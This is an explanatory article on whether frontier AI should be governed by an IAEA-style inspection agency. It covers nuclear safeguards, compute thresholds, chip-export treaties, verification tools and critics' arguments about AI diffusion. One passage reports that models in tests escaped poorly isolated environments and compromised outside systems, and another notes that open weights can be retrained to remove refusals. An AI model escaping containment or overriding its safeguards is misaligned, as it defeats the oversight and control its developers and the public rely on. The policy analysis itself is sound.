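# Alternatives to a nuclear-style international agency for governing AI

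## What a nuclear-style agency does and what governing AI involves

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body in Vienna that checks whether states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Since 2023, some politicians, scientists and technology executives have proposed a similar agency for artificial intelligence, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The new agency's inspectors would check whether states meet their treaty obligations, as the IAEA's do. Critics argue that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as uranium. They prefer international standards, national licences for powerful models, monitoring of the computing power that AI needs, and safety testing coordinated by several governments. Choosing between these proposals requires knowing what the IAEA does, which is narrower than its reputation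 suggests, and how AI models are developed and distributed.

### How the IAEA checks a state

The agency dates from 1957, but most of its inspection work rests on a later treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of declarations, material accounting and inspections. The agency inspects these states most thoroughly, because each signs an agreement covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have a looser arrangement. They offer a list of facilities and the agency selects from it, according to the IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms.

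Each state's accounting system first measures the nuclear material that plants receive, produce, ship and lose, and compiles the results into a report of the country's holdings, according to a tutorial by NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. The state sends this report to the agency in Vienna. Mines and ore mills are outside the ordinary accounts. Full accounting starts once the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so the agency doesn't have to track every shipment of ore.

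Inspectors then repeat the count. They tally fuel assemblies, rods and containers of powder, take their own measurements, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records, according to a description in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The underlying sum is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

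At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the answer is rarely exactly zero because every measurement has some error, so inspectors have to judge whether a gap is too large for error to explain. They also have to check whether the state is cheating. The IAEA's glossary lists several methods, including replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, falsifying records, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection.

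Inspectors who match a declaration to the contents of a plant can show that the declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. The agency focused mostly on declared sites until the 1990s, when it emerged that some states with full agreements had undeclared material and activities elsewhere. In 1997 the agency's Board approved a model for an additional protocol that states may sign to give inspectors more information and wider access.

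Every year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state. It gathers information, plans an approach for that country, carries out inspections and then judges the results, according to its *Safeguards explained*. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 190 states, by its own count in DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. It reached full conclusions for 175 of those states. The other 15 still used an old protocol for states with very little nuclear material, which limits what inspectors can verify.

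### The number that makes it measurable

The IAEA uses a figure called the significant quantity to judge how much missing material matters. It is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below that level, it rises to 75 kg of uranium-235 because the material needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon.

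A second figure, the conversion time, is the estimated time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. It is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors use the two figures to work out how large a loss they must be able to detect, and how quickly.

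They also let outsiders estimate how many bombs a stockpile could supply. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* gives the IAEA's estimate of one Iranian stockpile as 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is consistent with the agency head's warning of as many as ten bombs.

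Analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argue in a paper on the website of NPEC, a non-proliferation research centre, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth of their current size, or roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. Lowering them would make the inspectors' job much harder but wouldn't change the method, because inspectors would still measure the same materials by weight.

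### What happens when the numbers do not match

The IAEA first asks the state to explain a discrepancy, since there may be a good explanation. If there is none, Article XII of the IAEA's Statute sets out the next steps. The inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to fix the problem immediately and reports the case to the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

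Under the standard agreement, the Board can make a report whenever the agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion, meaning the use of nuclear material for a forbidden purpose, so it does not need proof of a bomb programme (Carlson, 2022, *IAEA safeguards*). The negotiators chose this wording because inspectors were unlikely to find a finished weapon. The wording still leaves much to judgement. Carlson suggests that the evidence should make diversion more likely than not, and he complains that the agency had worked for decades without accepted definitions of either "diversion" or "non-compliance". By 2022 the Board had made such reports on six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

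The agency's own enforcement powers are modest. If a state fails to correct itself, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment that the agency or its members supplied. The General Conference, in which all members sit, can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. The Statute provides for no fines, trade sanctions or use of force, and a state that never relied on the agency's help has little to lose if that help is withdrawn. As Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, the agency inspects and evaluates evidence, while punishment depends on the Security Council and on what individual governments, especially the great powers, are willing to do. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, which is why The Times of Israel described them as unlikely when the Board referred Iran to the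 Council in September 2026.

The IAEA also does not decide who may buy nuclear technology. Exporting countries settle that among themselves, chiefly in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which lists goods that its members will sell only under certain conditions. The IAEA is not a member. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would therefore check compliance, but governments would still need another way to deny access and punish violations.

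### How a frontier model is made and how it spreads

Developers train and run frontier AI on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Only a few companies can design these chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. The computing power the chips supply is called compute. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. They begin at random values. The chips work through an enormous stock of text in small fragments called tokens, predict each next token, and adjust the weights slightly so that the next prediction is better. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a common rule of thumb gives the total:

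training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The six comes from about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four to work out the correction. For a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly the scale of a large model of 2024, the rule gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take nearly 3,000 years to do this, while 16,000 such chips would take about 65 days. Developers then train the model further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks that a computer can mark. During this later stage, the model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some dangerous requests.

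Training produces a file of the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, the file for the model in the example is 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model on one or two servers, without repeating the training that took thousands of chips.

Users reach a model in one of two ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The host can check who the customers are, keep records, block some requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People can then copy the model, run it in private and retrain it, including to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Theft of the weights has much the same effect.

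A rival can also acquire a model's abilities without obtaining the file. It can train a comparable model from scratch, which becomes cheaper as algorithmic efficiency improves and the same capability requires less compute. Or it can collect a hosted model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

### Excludability and diffusion

Excludability is the degree to which those who control something can keep others from getting it without permission. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holders to others. Low excludability usually speeds up diffusion, but a capability can spread even when excludability is high. For example, a company may guard its model's weights perfectly and still see a competitor match the model a year later.

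| | Enriched uranium | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In one place at a time | On the host's servers | On every machine with a copy |
| Who can deny access | Exporters, plant operators, states | The host | Nobody, once copies circulate |
| Can the owner take it back? | Yes, physically | Yes, by closing the account | No |
| How the capability spreads | Purchase, theft, new enrichment plants | Theft of weights, imitation, rival training | Copying |

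Besides being rare, uranium is suited to inspection because inspectors can track its quantity. When a kilogram leaves one store, that store is a kilogram short, and the missing kilogram has to turn up somewhere else. But a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector who counted every file in the data centre would find nothing missing.

Chips are closer to uranium because they are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, which is why much of the research on AI agreements focuses on them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports two limits to this comparison, which Sastry and colleagues identified in a 2024 study of compute: chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Small-scale use is even harder to detect. *Artificial Intelligence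 Governance* (2023), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that any ordinary-looking office could house a criminal AI operation, whereas nuclear power plants are massive.

AI also has no equivalent of a significant quantity of nuclear material. The closest thing is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Anyone who knows how much compute a training run used can check whether it exceeds the threshold. But unlike the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb, which is fixed by physics, the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls as methods improve, so a threshold that is right one year may be too high a few years later.

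In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. She argues that most proliferation crises were disputes over where to draw that line, and that states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Her argument weakens the claim that AI is too ambiguous to regulate. It does less to address the problem that AI can be copied, which negotiation cannot change.

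### Four tests

An arrangement for governing frontier AI can fail because states refuse it, because cheats go unnoticed, because the technology slips out from under it, or because it comes too late. Each kind of failure suggests a test:

1. Adoption: do governments take up the approach, including those of the countries where frontier developers work?
2. Verification: can someone other than the party under the rules check that it complies?
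3. Durability: does the approach still work once the capability has spread beyond its first holders?
4. Timing: is it in force before the harm that it is supposed to prevent?

The IAEA has been very successful at adoption, with safeguards agreements in force in 191 states by its own count of 30 June 2025. It verifies compliance well where inspectors have access and poorly where they don't. Durability was fairly easy to achieve because enrichment plants are expensive and nuclear material is hard to get. Its record on timing is poor. Röhrlich points out that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War; the non-proliferation treaty came another eleven years later, and the protocol against undeclared activities almost thirty years after that. An AI agency could match the IAEA's success with governments and still fail if it developed as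 slowly.

### How the nuclear comparison entered the AI debate

The comparison became prominent in 2023, though scholars had made it earlier. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May and again on a world tour in June, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea of a similar watchdog. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from the secrecy of the 1940s to the safety rules for power stations. She finds that the IAEA is a frequent model for an AI institution, but most of the analyses that discuss it also stress its limits. She argues that the analogy can be useful without a close likeness because it supplies concepts, draws attention to schemes that failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Many authors in her sample conclude that copying any single existing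 institution would be a mistake. Since she included only works that engage with a nuclear case, her review cannot show how nuclear models compare with others.

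## The case for an international AI agency

The first calls for an "IAEA for AI" gave few details. In 2023 OpenAI suggested the IAEA as a model for overseeing the most advanced AI systems, with an authority that could inspect them, require audits and limit deployment once a project passed some threshold of capability or compute. Critics soon objected that nobody had shown how AI would cause a catastrophe, that private companies dominate the field, and that software is intangible, according to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*.

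Belfield (2024), a University of Cambridge researcher, supports an international agency but complains that nobody had put forward a substantive plan for one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is Belfield's attempt to supply that plan, and it also gives the fullest account of why national laws might not be enough.

### Why national rules might not be enough

Suppose one country makes developers test their models and guard the weights. A developer elsewhere skips both steps, thieves copy its model, and criminals use it against targets in the first country. The first country suffers the harm but has no authority over the developer. It may also lose business to the country with looser rules. Belfield calls a state that attracts developers through loose rules a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and expects governments with strict rules to want protection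 from it.

AI has already caused some harm. During tests, models have escaped from poorly isolated environments and compromised outside systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of a Reuters story. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year. He warned that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of AI, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

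In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors into chemical plants. Their precedents support international cooperation more clearly than they support an inspection agency, since controlling infectious disease relies mostly on governments reporting their own outbreaks.

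The argument for inspectors is that a government that slows down its own developers wants to know that its competitors are doing the same, and can't easily find out alone. In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their first arms control agreements using satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spies, because Moscow had refused on-site inspections. A satellite can find a large data centre too, but it can't easily show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. And a government accused on the basis of secret intelligence can deny the charge. An inspector who works for neither side could look inside, confirm that the rules were being followed, and keep the owner's trade secrets.

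Inspectors also need something to count, and supporters think AI resembles nuclear technology most in this respect. Belfield points to the "sheer physicality, scarcity and cost" of frontier training and estimates that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

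A rough calculation shows how much hardware a cheat would have to hide. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a deadline of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

That many chips fill a large building and draw tens of megawatts. But if better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, about 3,200 chips would be enough, and they would be much easier to conceal. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme depends on more compute remaining the main route to better models. He writes that the scheme would be much less compelling if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

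### Belfield's four institutions

The plan starts with national law. Developers would notify their government before training a model above a compute threshold. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard, although the EU's threshold is ten times lower. As models became more dangerous, developers would have to submit a risk assessment, with a structured argument that the training run was acceptably safe, and eventually get the regulator's approval. Data centre operators would report how customers use their chips. Independent testers would examine the model during and after training, and the regulator could hold back its release.

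Developers would also have to protect the weights against theft. Belfield uses a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. He reports that in 2024 no company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The top levels, meant to stop hostile states, would require intrusive vetting of staff, windowless workrooms and a ban on personal devices. He doubts that any company would accept this unless its competitors had to as well.

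An International AI Agency would then align the national systems. It would write common standards, monitor compliance, and help more countries benefit from AI through shared research, training and computing facilities. The last task follows the IAEA's dual mandate to promote nuclear energy as well as police it. Belfield expects the AI agency to grow out of cooperation between government testing institutes and the regular international AI summits.

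The agency's early monitoring would be undemanding. Staff would check that companies had published the safety policies they promised, and compare the companies' claims with outside testers' findings. Remote checks on chips would follow, designed to confirm how much computing had taken place without revealing its content. Visits to data centres would come last, and inspectors might only examine randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield treats these visits as a distant goal, because the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its model for full inspections.

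The third institution is a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly forbids members to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. Only a handful of governments would have to join at first, because the crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The agreement would also leave most of the chip trade unaffected, because it would cover only about one in 400,000 chips.

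Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would pay for a joint project to train the largest models. The United States would make the final decisions, and its partners would expect to be consulted. Belfield compares the project to the F-35 fighter, which the United States develops with its allies, though he admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. He rejects the common label "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, because frontier AI has military uses and rival states could not safely share it.

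Belfield ranks this joint project against a purely private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. The joint project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. He also warns that it could reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, concentrating a great deal of power. The case for an agency doesn't depend on the joint project, because inspectors could supervise several competing companies, just as the IAEA supervises many operators.

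### How chips would reward membership

The IAEA has little to take away from a state that breaks the rules. Belfield would therefore make each level of the system a condition for getting chips.

| Who wants chips | What they must do | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Follow its government's frontier AI rules | Permission to build up a large stock of advanced chips |
| A state | Meet the agency's standards and accept monitoring | The right to import advanced chips in quantity |
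| A partner in the allied project | Contribute money or resources and accept strict security | A share in the project that has first call on the newest chips |

The reward keeps its value because chips become outdated quickly. A country that stockpiled them would fall behind within a few years, or even months, so it would have to stay in good standing to buy the next generation. Uranium gives a supplier much less leverage, since a stockpile is as useful in ten years as it is today.

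The same feature makes the punishment slow. A state that the agency found in breach would lose future deliveries but keep the chips it already had, and a training run takes only months. Belfield discusses chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded permission. These would speed up the punishment, but manufacturers would first have to develop them and build them into new products.

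He also says export limits encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and research into training with less compute. He adds that governments could resent a treaty that allows some states a powerful technology and denies it to others, a long-standing complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might object.

China is the most serious difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely than a universal one, because of the general hostility between Washington and Beijing, China's objections to existing export controls, and Western fears of espionage. He argues that his treaty would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the current controls do not. But an allied agency would not put the two governments with the most reason to fear each other's AI under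 the same inspectors, which is what makes a neutral agency attractive.

The national rules at the base of the plan have also weakened in the United States, the country that matters most. Belfield built partly on a US executive order that required developers to report large training runs, and President Trump revoked it in 2025. The safety accord that six large technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report.

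### Which of the IAEA's tools carry over

A new agency would need working methods as well as legal powers. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an equivalent of each for both model development and compute. She takes no position on whether such an agency should exist.

The IAEA draws on three streams of information: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and outside material such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the streams with one another. A state that wants to deceive them must therefore make its false declaration fit evidence that it doesn't control. Krawec recommends the same overlap for AI, and assesses each possible tool on four kinds of feasibility:

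- Technical: how complex would it be to build?
- Institutional: could one party do it alone, or would governments have to cooperate?
- Political: who would be interested, willing and able to do it?
- Temporal: could it be ready within about a year, or would it take years or decades?

The IAEA's Open Source Information System does best of the three tools Krawec discusses at length. Software searches the web for keywords connected with nuclear technology, adds new material twice a day, and labels each item by country, facility and likely relevance. Analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the labels and throwing out useless items. An AI version could collect model announcements, research papers, patents and shipping records for chips. Krawec rates its feasibility as high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She concedes that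 it would miss whatever developers kept out of public view.

Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as details of trade in uranium ore concentrate, and can report more often than once a year. AI companies already do something comparable when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. They could add known cases of misuse or fuller results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This works only if companies cooperate, though she thinks the threat of legislation might encourage them.

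Krawec gives a low rating to the physical inventory listing, the itemised list of a plant's nuclear material on which the IAEA's accounting depends. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of a data centre's chips, processors, memory, networking gear and cooling systems. She rates it low because no authority exists that could demand the list, not because she finds the hardware hard to list. The rating is therefore weak evidence against an agency, since creating one would remove that obstacle.

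It isn't strong evidence for an agency either. The two better-rated tools can start without one, and Krawec suggests placing a research programme on verification inside an existing organisation, such as the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, before anyone negotiates a new treaty body.

### Borrowing parts of the IAEA

Few of the detailed proposals would copy the IAEA wholesale, although critics sometimes write as if supporters wanted to. Belfield's comes closest, but his agency would begin with published documents and remote checks, oversee companies' projects as well as states' commitments, and rely on a separate treaty to control exports. Krawec borrows individual tools from the IAEA but leaves the institution aside.

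*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that could stop any training run above a set amount of compute, which the IAEA was never designed to provide. One of the authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The proposal borrows inspections from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and export restrictions from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate controls on sensitive goods. It adds hardware that limits how much computing a cluster of chips can do. To partly address the problem of thresholds going out of date, experts would regularly test models on a broad set of tasks, and could revise the limit when a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. Until such tests become more precise, the paper recommends a large safety margin.

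In October 2026, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter calling for an international body with a more limited role than a nuclear-style agency. They are concerned about models capable of serious cyberattacks. According to Report, the body would set containment standards for isolating such models and keep a registry of major security incidents that should eventually become public. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, because they don't think voluntary commitments are enough.

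Unlike the IAEA, a standards body with a registry can't by itself enter sites, check declarations or refer a case to the Security Council. It learns of an accident after the fact, usually from the organisation responsible. "Independent oversight" could develop into inspection, but only if governments gave the overseers access and agreed in advance on what would follow a bad finding. The smaller proposal could start sooner, however. The scientists ask developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on a formal system. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades.

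Belfield also answers some of the objections from 2023. One is that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, and he replies that testing will produce the evidence they need. Another is that AI is intangible. He replies that this is true of a finished model but not of the chips and electricity used to make it. This second reply is sound, but it applies only until a model's weights leave the developer's facilities.

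### What the head of the IAEA thinks

Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, is not among the supporters. In July 2026 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published an article titled *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* ("Grossi opposes global control of artificial intelligence"), though his quoted remarks are milder than the headline. He said he was no great supporter of what people call AI governance, since nobody could put developments in Russia, China and the United States into one bag and pretend to be governing them. He wanted a practical approach with some common criteria, and close work with the leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees.

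Grossi explained his position more clearly on 23 July, in a debate with other candidates for UN Secretary-General. He acknowledged the calls for an IAEA for AI but said that "the diffuse way in which models are developed makes that difficult", according to *UN Secretary-General Race*, from the Nigerian news site Legit.ng. He proposed a collaborative platform where participants would define rules of behaviour, without stifling innovation and with humans kept in the loop.

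His opinion matters because he knows what inspections require. He was also seeking a job that any permanent member of the Security Council could deny him, which may have made him reluctant to propose inspecting American or Chinese companies.

Grossi and Belfield disagree about how concentrated AI development is, and each is considering a different stage of it. Belfield's agency would have strong control over training, which only a few companies can afford at the largest scale, and much less control over the copying and adapting of models afterwards.

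## The argument that AI spreads too easily for nuclear-style control

Belfield's agency would have something to inspect for as long as frontier training needs large stocks of scarce chips. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American scholars of defence technology, think that this scarcity is partial and won't last. Their argument, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), runs as follows:

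1. Nuclear controls work as an export cartel. Its members supply countries that want nuclear energy and refuse those that want weapons.
2. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get without them.
3. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. AI has no equivalent input.
4. Controls modelled on the nuclear ones are therefore unlikely to stop AI from spreading.

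Most of the dispute is about step 3. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese firms have strong commercial reasons to learn to make their own. Expertise slightly below the leading edge is already spreading, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. The finished model is software, which its owner usually wants to sell widely.

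Nuclear know-how leaked too. Hatz cites a study by the philosopher Toby Ord of how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The bomb still spread slowly, because a country that knew how to build one also needed the material. Similarly, controls on AI could still work after its methods leaked if developers also needed chips that others could withhold.

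Step 1 describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group better than it describes the IAEA. The agency's inspections help the group, since exporters want to know where their uranium ends up. But inspecting and refusing to sell are separate jobs, so an argument against one isn't automatically an argument against the other.

### General use and gradual advantage

Horowitz and Kahn also reject the comparison because AI has broader uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the technology's most important geopolitical use is the bomb. AI is useful in almost every industry, and even armed forces will mostly use it for tasks such as helping commanders make decisions. Cutting a country off from AI would therefore do much more economic damage than refusing it a reactor, and would give that country a stronger motive to evade the controls.

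Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear inspectors have a recognisable line to watch. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has nearly 50 nuclear energy partners on roughly those terms. No such line separates a model that helps to design medicines from one that helps to make a neurotoxin. Röhrlich's history of disputes over the nuclear line makes this contrast less sharp, although those disputes concerned physical processes. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the American science policy group FAS, argues that AI risks arise from the way capabilities, institutions and infrastructure interact, whereas export controls deal with discrete technologies.

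Horowitz and Kahn's other reason is that even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the advantage from AI, like that from combustion engines or aircraft carriers, depends on performance. They count this against the nuclear model, but it also lowers the standard that controls have to meet. A single secret bomb is a disaster for non-proliferation, but a smuggled AI model that is a year out of date may hardly affect the balance between great powers, so controls could be worth having even if some models get past them.

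Some kinds of misuse depend mostly on whether a model passes a certain level of capability. If a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, a terrorist doesn't need a better model.

### Two earlier objections

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, rejected the IAEA model for Chatham House, a research institute in London. They considered the IAEA extraordinarily successful, but attributed much of that success to the physics of nuclear materials, which have measurable signatures that let inspectors find tiny traces of secret work. Because AI is mostly software, they concluded that similar safeguards would fail. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI, and that fear of one was drawing attention away from harm to ethnic minorities and other vulnerable people.

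Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, focused more on politics. He argued that states act together only after they agree on what the threat is, and that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. He wanted researchers to keep looking for one.

New evidence could resolve Stewart's objection and part of the Chatham House critique. Models have already escaped from test environments, which gives governments a documented way that AI could cause serious harm, though not extinction. But Horowitz and Kahn's objection would still hold even if every government were convinced of the risk, because a downloaded model would be no easier to recall.

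### Whether a delay is enough

Step 2, read literally, sets a standard that nuclear controls don't meet either. Iran learned to enrich its own uranium, and North Korea built a bomb. The controls made both programmes slower and more expensive, and kept many other countries from trying. Horowitz and Kahn concede that export controls on AI can also create a "window of time" before competitors catch up, and say governments then have to decide how to use it.

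The length of that window depends on what the controls are meant to stop. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at a given time, and the cost of reaching it keeps rising. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. It may be very expensive to reach at first, but the cost falls quickly once somebody has done it.

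The training run in the earlier calculation needed about 32,000 chips. Suppose that the number needed for the same capability fell by two-thirds each year:

32,000 → 10,700 → 3,600 → 1,200 → 400 → 130

At the assumed rate, the number of chips needed for this capability would fall below 3,000 in the third year, and inspectors who could reliably find only clusters of that size or larger could no longer reliably detect it. A slower fall would give them longer. The most advanced models, by contrast, need more and more computing power. Belfield thought in 2024 that the largest training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, which would be hard to hide.

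Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. As it shrank, controls would become more intrusive and less effective. At first the authorities would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. They count both open-weight models and paid access to hosted ones, which makes the spread look somewhat less controllable than it is, since a host can still cut users off. A delay of months could help software companies fix known flaws, but it would do little for a government that still had to build a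 vaccine factory.

### Which agencies the argument rules out

An agency could do several jobs, and only one of them needs a cartel.

| Task | Does it need an input that outsiders cannot get? | What happens as AI spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Deny dangerous AI to states or criminals | Yes | Fails once the capability is cheap or downloadable |
| Check that rivals limit their largest training runs | No, but inspectors must be able to detect the runs | Works while frontier training needs large clusters |
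| Set safety standards | No | More developers have to adopt them |
| Investigate accidents and attacks | No | More cases, often harder to trace |

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles even though neither could stop the other from building them. Two AI powers could likewise agree to limit their largest training runs and let inspectors check compliance. Toner doubts that control features built into chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might help to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

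The argument is even weaker against an agency that writes standards or investigates incidents, such as the body that about 400 researchers called for in October 2026. Horowitz and Kahn themselves admire the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel. Belfield notes that such bodies certify whole jurisdictions and have no non-proliferation treaty supporting them, whereas the agency he proposes would monitor individual companies and sites, as the IAEA does. Afina and Lewis also want an international agency, but would model it on the UN's climate science panel or its telecommunications agency, which regularly revises its rules.

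A different objection does apply to such agencies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. An agency might therefore certify a model as safe because it failed to ask the right question. The IAEA has a similar problem with undeclared sites, but it can at least account for the nuclear material at declared ones, whereas testers have no comparable method even for a declared model.

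The spread of AI can even be a reason to want something like the IAEA. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions on open-weight models may push users towards foreign hosts, smuggled chips and unmonitored machines. He concludes that a multilateral body should help govern how people run the models, with checks built into the hardware. His evidence that restrictions would push users this way is uneven. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. This shows that staff ignore office rules, but it is weak evidence of how criminals would respond to a law.

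### Chip controls and the value of a lead

Horowitz and Kahn's argument also counts against chip controls meant to keep AI away from everyone else indefinitely, but it is much weaker against those meant only to limit who can train the largest models. Toner says that export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but have a better chance of limiting clusters of several hundred thousand chips. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American controls a modest intervention, and doubt only that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities from the public.

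Gomes reports that US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or a sixth of the 32,000 in the earlier example of a training run. That would be too few for the training run, but plenty for adapting and running existing models. Other networks may have smuggled more.

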